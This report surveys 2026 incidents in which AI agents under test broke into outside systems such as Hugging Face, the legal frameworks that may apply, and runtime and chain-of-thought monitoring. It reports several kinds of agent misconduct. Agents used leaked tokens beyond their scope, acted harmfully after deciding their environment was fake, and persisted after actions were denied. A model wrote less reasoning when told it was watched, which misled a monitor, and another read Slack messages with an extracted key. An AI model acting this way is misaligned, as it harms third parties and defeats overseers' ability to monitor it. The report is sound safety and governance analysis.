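Prediction failed in every case, but Anthropic's later work suggests that this was avoidable. The company had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its limits. When it built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. A test before release could therefore have revealed the tendency if someone had thought of the scenario. The newer models acted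 harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% figure may overstate how often they would harm a real target.

### What the incidents imply about products

Many people attribute the incidents to faulty tests. The testers had removed safeguards that customers get, given agents impossible tasks and, in two cases, left internet access open. AISI says that the configurations it tested aren't commercially available. OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as "an outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The incidents are unlikely to have been a stunt to show off the companies' products, a possibility that some commentators raised, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. They involved break-ins at other companies that looked criminal and, in OpenAI's case, an embarrassing list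 of missed warnings.

The companies' tests of their safeguards support the faulty-test reading. OpenAI found that its production harness and instructions could make such attacks far rarer, and that the automatic reviewer it offers with Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. Anthropic says the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. But the companies ran these checks themselves after they knew what to look for, and some safeguards failed. The reviewer Anthropic supplies with its programming agent would have blocked only two of the three incidents. A newer monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

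Customers use some of the models involved in the incidents (GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5), and Anthropic's models had their normal safety training. Some of Anthropic's partners also use Mythos 5 without its hacking safeguards, and the company is writing rules for them similar to those for testers. The incidents are much more relevant to these partners than to someone who uses a chatbot with every filter switched on.

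The measured rate of the behaviour depends on which runs one counts. Anthropic's July review found 6 bad runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, whereas AISI found 10 in 122, or about 1 in 12. Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have reached the internet, whether or not it did, while all of AISI's agents had access. Neither figure is an estimate for ordinary work, where few people ask an agent to attack anything.

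Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, took a middle position after the first two disclosures. It said they did not establish an industry-wide pattern but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical. AISI's case strengthens that view somewhat because a separate organisation saw similar conduct, though in models from the same two companies. AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside tests, but this is only mildly reassuring because Anthropic and the companies its models attacked did not notice earlier incidents for months.

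### Risk before release

The other reading is that the incidents show a danger before release, which release-time assurance doesn't cover. This reading is better supported because it doesn't depend on guesses about how products behave. Agents did real damage to Hugging Face during a safety test, and OpenAI never meant to release the model responsible for most of it. A report published with a new product would not have covered that model or the security of the laboratory that tested it.

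Developers usually measure what a model can do with its filters off, then use the results to decide which safeguards it needs. This order adds to the danger because the model is least restricted when its developer knows least about it. Both companies had been monitoring their internal programming agents but paid less attention to tests. Anthropic says that its earlier security drive missed "evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all".

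These incidents do not show that the remedy has to be new. Anthropic believes that a properly closed connection would have prevented its incidents, and AISI could have limited where its agents went online. OpenAI faced a harder problem because its agents found previously unknown flaws in the software, but it could still have stopped the tests in June or kept them stopped in July. Anthropic's new rules for outside testers are mostly ordinary precautions. Under them, testers should seal the environment by default, check the seal before each test, confirm that each task is solvable, and watch the run live with the power to end it.

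The incidents are therefore good evidence that companies need to apply known precautions earlier, and weaker evidence that they need new ones. The main exception is live monitoring of an agent's reasoning, because the method is still new and the agents in these cases sometimes misled themselves and the software that checked them. Applying known precautions earlier would still change assurance, because somebody would have to show that a test is safe to run, as well as that a product is safe to sell.

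That becomes more urgent if testers follow Brown's advice to use much larger budgets, because an agent without filters would have more time to find a way out.

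## Whether current law covers risk that arises after training

Four laws apply, or soon will, to developers of the most capable AI models: the EU's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois. All four impose duties that continue after a model's release. But the EU and California decide which models to cover mainly by training compute. Lawyers also disagree about whether the EU's law covers a model that its developer is only testing. The OpenAI and Anthropic agents that attacked other companies did so during tests.

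### Who has to comply

The EU AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this group. Under Article 55, providers of such models must evaluate them, report serious incidents, protect the models from cyberattack, and reduce risks from their development, release or use.

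California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) sets a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply only to developers that have crossed this threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue figure, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits.

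| Law | Start | Who must comply | Main continuing duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates | Keep assessing and reducing risk; report serious incidents without undue delay |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days |
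| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Undergo an annual independent audit, from 2028 |

New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the law's revenue threshold, while the EU can fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover.

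### Inference compute in the EU's code of practice

In *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they run, Ansari (2026) points out that the AI Act's threshold does not mention inference. However, the EU's 2025 code of practice mentions inference compute several times. The code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow it has to show the European Commission another adequate way of complying with Article 55.

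Companies that sign the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's code agree to run light tests at trigger points throughout a model's life, and they may define those points by inference compute. For full evaluations, they must use state-of-the-art methods to bring out the model's abilities, for example by adjusting its compute, harness and tools. They must bring out those abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could.

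Under the code, the company writes a report before release that explains why the risk is acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would fail. It must update the report if it has good reason to think the explanation no longer holds. The code's examples include new tools and more inference compute. If the company plans the change itself, such as selling a much longer reasoning mode, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change to customers. For its most capable models, it also sends an update at least every six months unless nothing relevant has changed. Srivastava's proposal that evidence should lapse when its conditions change is therefore already partly in force, at least for models whose developers follow the code.

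However, the code gives no token budget. It asks for "adequate compute budgets" and suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The closest it comes to a figure is in its rules on protecting models from theft, which describe an attacker who spends up to €1 million on one operation. At AISI's price of about $10 for 50 million tokens, €1 million would buy roughly 5 trillion tokens, or 50,000 times the largest budget in AISI's study.

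It is also unclear whether cheaper tokens count as an increase in inference compute. If costs fall 27-fold a year, Ruiloba Portilla's lower estimate, users can afford about five times as much inference every six months even if the company changes nothing. A regulator could reasonably expect an update, but the company could argue that the model and its limits are the same.

Companies must monitor their models after release. The suggested methods range from collecting user feedback to monitoring hidden chains of thought, so two companies could comply while learning very different amounts about their models. Companies must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the strongest version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

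The code sets deadlines for a first report on serious incidents:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights

The reporting period starts when the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so a report would have been due by 25 July if the code applied. Anthropic didn't discover an April attack until July, and no deadline would have made it report sooner, because the duty to report depends on the company's own monitoring.

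The AI Act also treats agents unevenly. The chapter covers models, not the systems that customers build with them, although providers must consider foreseeable harnesses and monitor their own products, such as ChatGPT. Other parts of the Act govern firms that build agents on someone else's model, and impose strict duties on "high-risk" systems, including some used in hiring and lending. A July amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

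### Four ways to stay under a training threshold

These duties apply only to models that qualify. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) identifies four techniques that could let a developer deploy a highly capable model without crossing a training-compute threshold.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model that took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, using another 2 × 10²⁴. The total is above the EU's threshold, but the new developer's own share is far below it. California counts both the original training and later modifications. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if they use more than a third of the original compute, and this developer used 22%.

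In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Under the AI Act's recitals, the compute used to generate synthetic training data counts towards the student's total, which partly deals with Ord's scenario of inference used in training. But the compute used to train the teacher is a separate matter. By Ord's rough formula, a teacher with 10¹² weights can write a trillion tokens for about 10²⁴ operations. If training the student takes another 5 × 10²⁴, the total is 6 × 10²⁴, which is under the EU's threshold even if training the teacher took 10²⁶. Pistillo and Villalobos also include other ways of reusing a model, namely kickstarting, in which an existing model guides the early training of a new one, and reincarnation, which carries over what an earlier model learned.

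A developer can expand a model by training a small one, using its weights as the starting point for a larger one, and continuing training. The larger model keeps some of what the small one learned, so training both can take less compute than training the larger model from scratch.

A developer can train a smaller model and use more inference on each task. The extra inference doesn't change the training total, so better accounting of training compute can't close the gap. In Ansari's example, an ability would need 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass but only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. By Ord's rule of thumb, making up for 100 times less training compute takes about 700 times as much inference, which a user with one important task might still afford.

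The usual real-world example is DeepSeek-R1. Caparelli Piochi notes in *The Inference Gap*, presented at ICML 2026, that R1 matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after about 3.5 × 10²⁴ training operations, roughly a third of the EU's threshold. This shows that a leading model could fall below the threshold. It is weaker evidence that inference compute can replace training compute, because o1 also reasoned at length and R1's developers may simply have trained their model more efficiently.

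Efficient training may matter more than any deliberate loophole. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Those models fall below California's threshold, although many may be above the EU's. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁵ in about two years.

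### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds reply that training compute only has to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Ansari agrees that it is useful for this, and cites Pistillo and others, who defend thresholds as a practical tool but accept that capability tests and monitoring are also needed. A regulator can estimate training compute before a model is finished, but can't do the same for most test results. Ord's point that the most heavily trained models also benefit from extra inference supports using thresholds in this way.

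The EU's threshold creates a presumption, but the Commission can also designate a model that falls below it. The criteria for designation include the model's autonomy, scalability and access to tools, according to *Chapter V* in the law firm Hannes Snellman's edition of the Act. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law. It could use either power to cover a small model that performs well with a large inference budget, provided that officials know about the model.

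A compute threshold can also cover too many models. The chairs who led drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, but warned of estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold or consider tests of ability. A higher threshold would exempt ordinary models, but also more of the efficient ones that Kaplan describes.

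Revenue thresholds are a poor way to cover capable models that fall below a compute threshold. The main duties in California's SB 53 apply only to developers that meet both thresholds, so the revenue test exempts small companies without adding any large ones. A company with $50 billion in revenue that never trained a model above 10²⁶ operations would fall outside the law. If it had trained one, it would have to publish a safety framework, but the framework would have to cover only models above the compute threshold. To close the gap, legislators would have to apply the duties to all of a large developer's highly capable models, whatever their training compute. SB 53 does require a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, starting by January 2027.

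California's duty to report incidents is also narrow. Most types of "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Another type covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. The attack on Hugging Face probably meets none of these definitions, whereas the EU's code explicitly lists cyberattacks.

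### Models that stay inside the company

California's SB 53 addresses internal deployment more clearly than the EU's law does. It requires large developers to manage catastrophic risk from "internal use" of their frontier models. They must also send summaries of their assessments of this risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, so it clearly covers agents. The law has no provisions specific to inference compute. The New York and Illinois laws resemble California's and probably have the same strengths and gaps.

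The AI Act doesn't mention internal deployment by name, but *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) argues that the Act covers most of it. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service, which includes supplying it for their own use in the Union, and to companies elsewhere if people in the Union use the system's output. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, so a law that applied only from release would have missed that use.

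Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market or enters service, except for testing in real-world conditions. Pistillo concludes that testing before internal deployment is arguably exempt, but that internal use is covered unless scientific research is its only purpose.

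Companies have good counterarguments. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models, which the Act defines to exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. "Own use in the Union" may not cover work at an office in California. The Act also defines real-world testing as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, a definition that poorly fits an agent that gets out by accident.

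The exemption is harder to defend for a model that was already on the market when it carried out an attack, so the Commission would have to establish whether this was true of each model that customers now use. The case for the exemption is strongest for the unreleased research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.

### The Commission's inquiries

*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) reported that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July. Its AI Office gained enforcement powers two days later. By early September, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, MLex (2026) reported. It told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately.

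Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was not enough for legal certainty. Lagodinsky said the Act needs an update if the exemption really covers agents that escape from tests. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said the Act can't be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

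In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The security questions include whether models run in environments they can't escape. On 9 October, the Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control and on how well people can monitor models, according to the Commission.

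As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that they could begin in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. People familiar with the matter suggested that the Commission could avoid the research exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

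That theory fits Article 55's reference to risks from "development" and the code's statement that companies should assess risk both before and after release. It works best for a model that is later sold. If the model is never sold, the Commission would need to show that internal use counts as placing it on the market, or that the failure also concerned the company's released models.

The Act lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Some lawyers still doubt the Commission's powers, and Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told MLex that the AI Office can't restrict models and can do no more than impose fines. Staffing may limit enforcement more than legal powers do. The Next Web put the enforcement unit at 36 people in July, while the chairs of the code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit alone.

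### Guidance for organisations that deploy agents

Most companies that use agents don't train frontier models, so the state laws and the EU's code don't apply to them directly. Governments have mainly offered them voluntary guidance. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) asks organisations to limit an agent's tools and access before using it, make named people accountable, test and monitor the agent, and tell users what it can do. The framework recommends human approval at important points and warns that people who approve many requests may stop checking them properly.

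The US standards agency NIST started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026 to encourage technical standards for secure agents that can work together. Part of its work covers identity and authorisation, or how to establish which agent is making a request, on whose behalf and with what permission. Security engineers have long asked these questions about people and ordinary software. They are harder to answer for agents because one agent may pass work to several others, and a log that records only the name of the person they act for won't show which agent acted.

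Neither effort adds a legal duty. Singapore's framework largely applies older principles of risk management and security to agents. NIST's work could add more, because companies can't consistently check an agent's identity across different products without shared technical standards. Buyers could also make such guidance binding on their suppliers by writing it into contracts. Neither effort specifies how much inference compute a test should use.

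### Bringing inference into the rules

Caparelli Piochi proposes three additions to the EU's code, none of which requires a research breakthrough. Providers would declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one call to the model. They would test for dangerous abilities at several budgets, up to the largest they sell. For high-risk uses, they would keep full logs of the model's reasoning and show them to auditors on request.

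The evidence is strongest for multi-budget testing, because AISI's hacking scores rose so much with larger budgets. The code already requires companies to adapt compute when they test, so the proposal would mainly make a general duty checkable by a regulator. It would also be fairly cheap at present budgets, since a full run of AISI's short hacking challenges would cost a few thousand dollars.

The budget declaration has a serious weakness because it applies to single calls, so a model limited to 100,000 tokens per call can still use 50 million in a job of 500 calls. Caparelli Piochi recognises that agents make hundreds of calls, and warns that their total inference can far exceed the compute used in training. That is plausible for all users combined, but not for one ordinary job. By Ord's figures, even a billion tokens on a model with 10¹² weights takes about 10²¹ operations, a ten-thousandth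 of a 10²⁵ training run. A declaration for agents would need to cover whole jobs or accounts, but many harnesses set no upper limit.

Outsiders could check some of these claims more easily than others:

| Claim | Who could check it | What they would still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The longest reasoning allowed in one call | Any customer, by trying to exceed it | Limits for staff and special customers |
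| The tokens used in a whole job | An auditor with the provider's logs | That the user didn't split the job between providers |
| Scores at the largest budget on sale | Government testers or outside evaluators with access to the model | That users won't find a better harness |
| Complete records of reasoning | An auditor who compares samples with billing records | That the written reasoning shows why the model acted |

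In the EU, the AI Office could do some of this itself. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out how providers must give the Office technical access to models and how it can appoint independent experts.

Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI at the inference stage. For 15 of them, a major provider already sells or uses the basic technology. Those 15 are not necessarily ready for regulators, because this rating doesn't cover whether the technology would withstand someone trying to defeat it, which Ansari assesses separately.

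The methods hold up when the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium skill, but none is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Someone who can fine-tune a model can also remove its built-in controls, although controls on the surrounding platform may survive. The ratings cover commercial services and rely on evidence from four vendors. A second person checked 7 of the 20 ratings, agreed exactly on 5, and rated the other 2 more cautiously.

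Inference rules would therefore work best on the large companies that current laws target, because an auditor can compare their logs, bills and test results. The rules would do little about models that people download and run on their own machines. For those models, Caparelli Piochi would require only a disclosure on the model card, and concedes that the proposals don't cover distillation.

Privacy also limits how far governments can monitor AI use after training. A government can inspect a few training runs without learning much about the public, but if it required companies to record each request, they would collect people's medical questions and business secrets. Ansari notes that the law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology. Restricting full logs to high-risk uses, as Caparelli Piochi suggests, reduces this problem, but someone must then decide which jobs are high-risk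 before the agent does them.

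## Monitoring agents while they work

Runtime monitoring, unlike testing before release, covers the jobs that agents actually do, and it can stop an agent as well as provide evidence about it. But a monitor can assess only the runs it has access to and the kinds of behaviour it can detect, and someone has to deal with its false alarms.

### What a monitor reads

The simplest record of an agent's work is a log of its tool calls and their results. If an agent deletes a database, the log usually shows it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that subtler misconduct is harder to detect this way. An agent that does badly at a task may have tried and failed, or it may have done badly on purpose, and its actions can look the same in both cases.

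A monitor that also reads the chain of thought may be able to tell the difference. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one agent wrote during the attack, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." A network log of the same step might have shown only a login with a valid key.

Monitors can also use activations, the numbers that a neural network computes as it works. A small program called a probe looks for patterns in them that tend to occur with certain behaviour. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system that starts with such probes, followed by a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally people. Layers like these save money because cheap checks can cover everything and expensive ones are needed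 only for what looks suspicious.

### Before, during or after the action

A monitor can block an action before it happens. In Codex's auto-review mode, a second model examines each request for a tool call that needs elevated permissions, then blocks the call or asks the user to confirm it. This can prevent harm altogether, but the agent has to wait for the review, and the reviewer doesn't examine calls that don't need elevated permissions.

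Other monitors run alongside the agent and flag possible problems. OpenAI added one to Astra when it released the model in September. The monitor reads the conversation, the agent's actions and its chain of thought for signs that the agent is exceeding its instructions. If it detects a serious problem, it can automatically pause or end the conversation. The agent doesn't have to wait for the monitor, but OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes.

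A company can also search its records afterwards, as Anthropic did when it found its models' break-ins months after they happened. Such a search can't undo the harm, but it lets the company warn the victims and improve its other monitors.

### Who stops a run

An alert is useful only if someone acts on it. In June, OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert. Under its new procedures, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. The most severe alerts page people at any hour, who may then end the experiment.

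They also have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a pause could come an hour after the monitor first flagged something. At the average pace of the Hugging Face attack, agents would take about 290 more actions in that time. OpenAI is building a system that ends a test if nobody answers the page, and eventually wants to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

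When a customer's agent is paused, the customer can sometimes review what it did and let it continue. This works well if the customer is the one at risk, because the owner of a file knows best whether the agent should have deleted it. It works less well if the agent is attacking someone else, who has no say in the decision.

### Replays and live use

Since August, OpenAI has required chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's level use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For models of Astra's class, the rule covers all tool use. AISI's general security system caught AISI's own agents only after they had acted. AISI is now introducing monitors that check each test as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the test's scope.

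The evidence that such monitors work comes partly from live use and partly from running them on old records:

| Claim | Type of evidence | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Codex's auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face runs it checked | Replay | Preliminary result |
| OpenAI's current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted security more than a day before the break-in | Replay | OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight |
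| Astra drew 34 serious flags in 54,218 coding tasks | Simulation based on OpenAI's internal work | Astra showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of runs |
| OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that staff had reported separately | Live use inside the company | Staff and monitor may have missed the same problems |
| OpenAI's monitor can pause Astra during customers' work | Live use | Describes what it can do, not how often it succeeds |

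In a replay, the agent can't react to the monitor. A live agent might try another route when the monitor blocks an action, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack rarely gave up. OpenAI now tests whether an agent retries or works around an action that auto-review has denied. A replay can also understate a monitor's value, since one early block might have prevented many of the later actions.

The best evidence from live monitoring predates the incidents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its own staff's coding runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered an alert of the highest severity.

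Replaying known attacks doesn't show how often a monitor would interrupt harmless work. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that detecting misconduct in one run is different from raising useful alerts across millions of runs, and that chain-of-thought monitoring therefore offers little practical protection.

### A thousand false alarms a day

Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor catches 80% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones:

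true alarms = 10 × 0.8 = 8

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Only about one alarm in 126 is real, and two harmful runs raise no alarm. The monitor would still do well on OpenAI's usual measure, g-mean², which is the share of harmful runs the monitor flags multiplied by the share of harmless runs it doesn't flag. Its score would be 0.8 × 0.999, or about 0.80. The score would be the same if half of all runs were harmful, so a manager can't use it to estimate how many false alarms there will be.

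The monitor raises so many false alarms because harm is so rare. In AISI's July test, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. On those 122 runs, it would have raised about 8 true alarms and probably no false ones. Companies can therefore monitor their most dangerous tests with few false alarms, which is a good reason to monitor those tests first.

The million ordinary runs trigger an alarm every 86 seconds. If checking each one takes half an hour, the company needs 504 hours of work a day, or 63 eight-hour shifts. The reviewers might also become careless after seeing 125 false alarms for every real one.

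The company could make the monitor less sensitive. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.001% but catches only half of the harmful runs. The staff then get 5 true alarms and 10 false ones, which a small team can handle, but the monitor misses 5 harmful runs instead of 2. To still catch 8 harmful runs with no more than 8 false alarms, the company would need a false-alarm rate of 0.0008%, which is 125 times lower than the original.

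A second automatic check is often a better solution. If it keeps 90% of the true alarms and dismisses 98% of the false ones, people see about 7 real cases and 20 false ones. The second check can be slow and expensive because it examines only 0.1% of runs. But these figures hold only if the second check doesn't share the first monitor's blind spots. If both rely on the same misleading reasoning text, the second check may dismiss the alarms that matter most.

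The right response also depends on how much harm a mistake could do. A company could automatically pause all 1,008 flagged runs and ask each user to check their own, so that each person reviews only one alarm. The delay is a nuisance for a coding job, but if an agent is helping to run a hospital's systems, an unnecessary pause could cause harm, so a person may need to decide whether to pause it. Paging someone in the middle of the night makes sense only for agents with enough access to do serious damage before morning.

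The number of flags people would have to review depends heavily on the severity threshold. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra's 34 serious flags amount to 0.063% of tasks, or about 630 in every million. Less serious flags appeared in 13.62% of tasks, which would be about 136,000 in every million, far too many for people to read. Some of the flags were correct. In one serious case, the user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages.

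### Whether the reasoning stays readable

A chain of thought is useful to a monitor only if the model needs to write down its reasoning, does so clearly and includes the parts that matter. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, says that the text often correlates with a model's internal computation but doesn't perfectly reflect it.

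OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that one model could detect another's cheating by reading its chain of thought. Penalising a model for "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and taught the model to hide its intent, so a developer can't safely fix a problem by training the model to stop writing about it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) recommended using chain-of-thought monitoring alongside other methods because it misses some misconduct and may be fragile.

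Results from 2026 suggest that they were right to worry. OpenAI and AISI tested how well models follow instructions about their own reasoning text, such as writing it only in lowercase. A model that can do this may also be able to keep incriminating material out of its reasoning. AISI also measured 50% time horizons on mathematics problems when the models couldn't write out any reasoning.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
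|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions about its reasoning (OpenAI, texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Follows instructions about its reasoning (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of mathematics problem solved without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

AISI notes that the last figure may be too high if Astra saw some of the problems in training. AISI could generally understand Astra's reasoning, but the text was more compressed than Sol's and contained more phrases with no clear meaning.

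In OpenAI's tests, Astra often wrote shorter reasoning that omitted the evidence a monitor needed. Most of the difference from Sol disappeared when the two models' reasoning was equally long. Monitors given everything generally did worse on Astra than on Sol, although monitors given only actions did better. In one test, Astra wrote less when told that a monitor was reading its reasoning. A monitor given only that reasoning missed some of the attacks OpenAI had told Astra to carry out, while one also given the actions caught them all.

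OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and concluded that the risk may be largely limited to harmful tasks that need no written reasoning. That may be too optimistic, because an agent could write down the innocent-looking parts of a harmful task and omit the rest. Models can also do a growing range of tasks without written reasoning.

The decline probably isn't limited to Astra. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026) found that models which predict text better after pre-training can also do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can give models more control over what they write. OpenAI expects monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent, though it calls its measures of these two abilities imperfect. *Evidence & Trends in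 AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening in AISI's pre-release tests, some faster than AISI expected.

Training might reverse some of this. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. Their measure is mutual information:

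I(reasoning; output) = H(output) − H(output | reasoning)

Here H is uncertainty, so the reward rises when reading the reasoning makes the output easier to predict. The method doesn't use a monitor's verdicts, so it avoids training the model to get favorable ones. It improved monitoring in all three test models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less useful. Nobody yet knows whether it would work as well on a frontier model whose reasoning had become less revealing on its own. Reasoning can also predict an action well without giving the real motive for it.

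Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that developers must not make AI more capable if doing so reduces people's ability to scrutinise it. OpenAI has said it won't accept a decline in that ability beyond some limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it didn't specify the limit.

### From records to a safety claim

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document their safety evidence before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually amount to a safety case, the kind of assurance case used in aviation and nuclear power. Monitoring records could support a claim such as "no more than 1 in 100,000 of this agent's runs involves serious misconduct".

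Live use offers far more data than testing does. By the rule of three, a company needs about 300,000 clean runs to support that claim. If the monitor catches only a fraction r of misconduct, the upper limit after n runs without a confirmed case becomes

p ≈ 3 / (r × n)

If r is 80%, the company needs 375,000 runs. At a million runs a day, it would collect them in nine hours without paying for extra tests. As with test runs, this works only if the runs are independent and the set-up stays the same.

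Finding r is difficult. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and separately audits its internal traffic. Simulated attacks show how well a monitor catches known types of misconduct, but the next incident may be of a new type. Random audits could find new types in principle, but if the monitor misses 2 harmful runs in a million, an audit of 1,000 unflagged runs has only a 0.2% chance of including one.

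When a model's reasoning reveals less, r is harder to estimate and models are harder to compare. In the simulation, the monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, which OpenAI presents as evidence that Astra behaves better. But Astra is also harder to monitor, so the monitor may have missed more of its misconduct. This would explain the whole difference only if the monitor caught Astra's misconduct less than half as often as Sol's. That would be a large gap, and OpenAI's other tests also suggest that Astra behaves better, so at least part of the improvement is probably real.

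The company would also need records of which runs the monitor covered, how quickly staff responded and what they decided. It should store these where agents can't change them. It can then publish some findings. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

### Cost, privacy and open models

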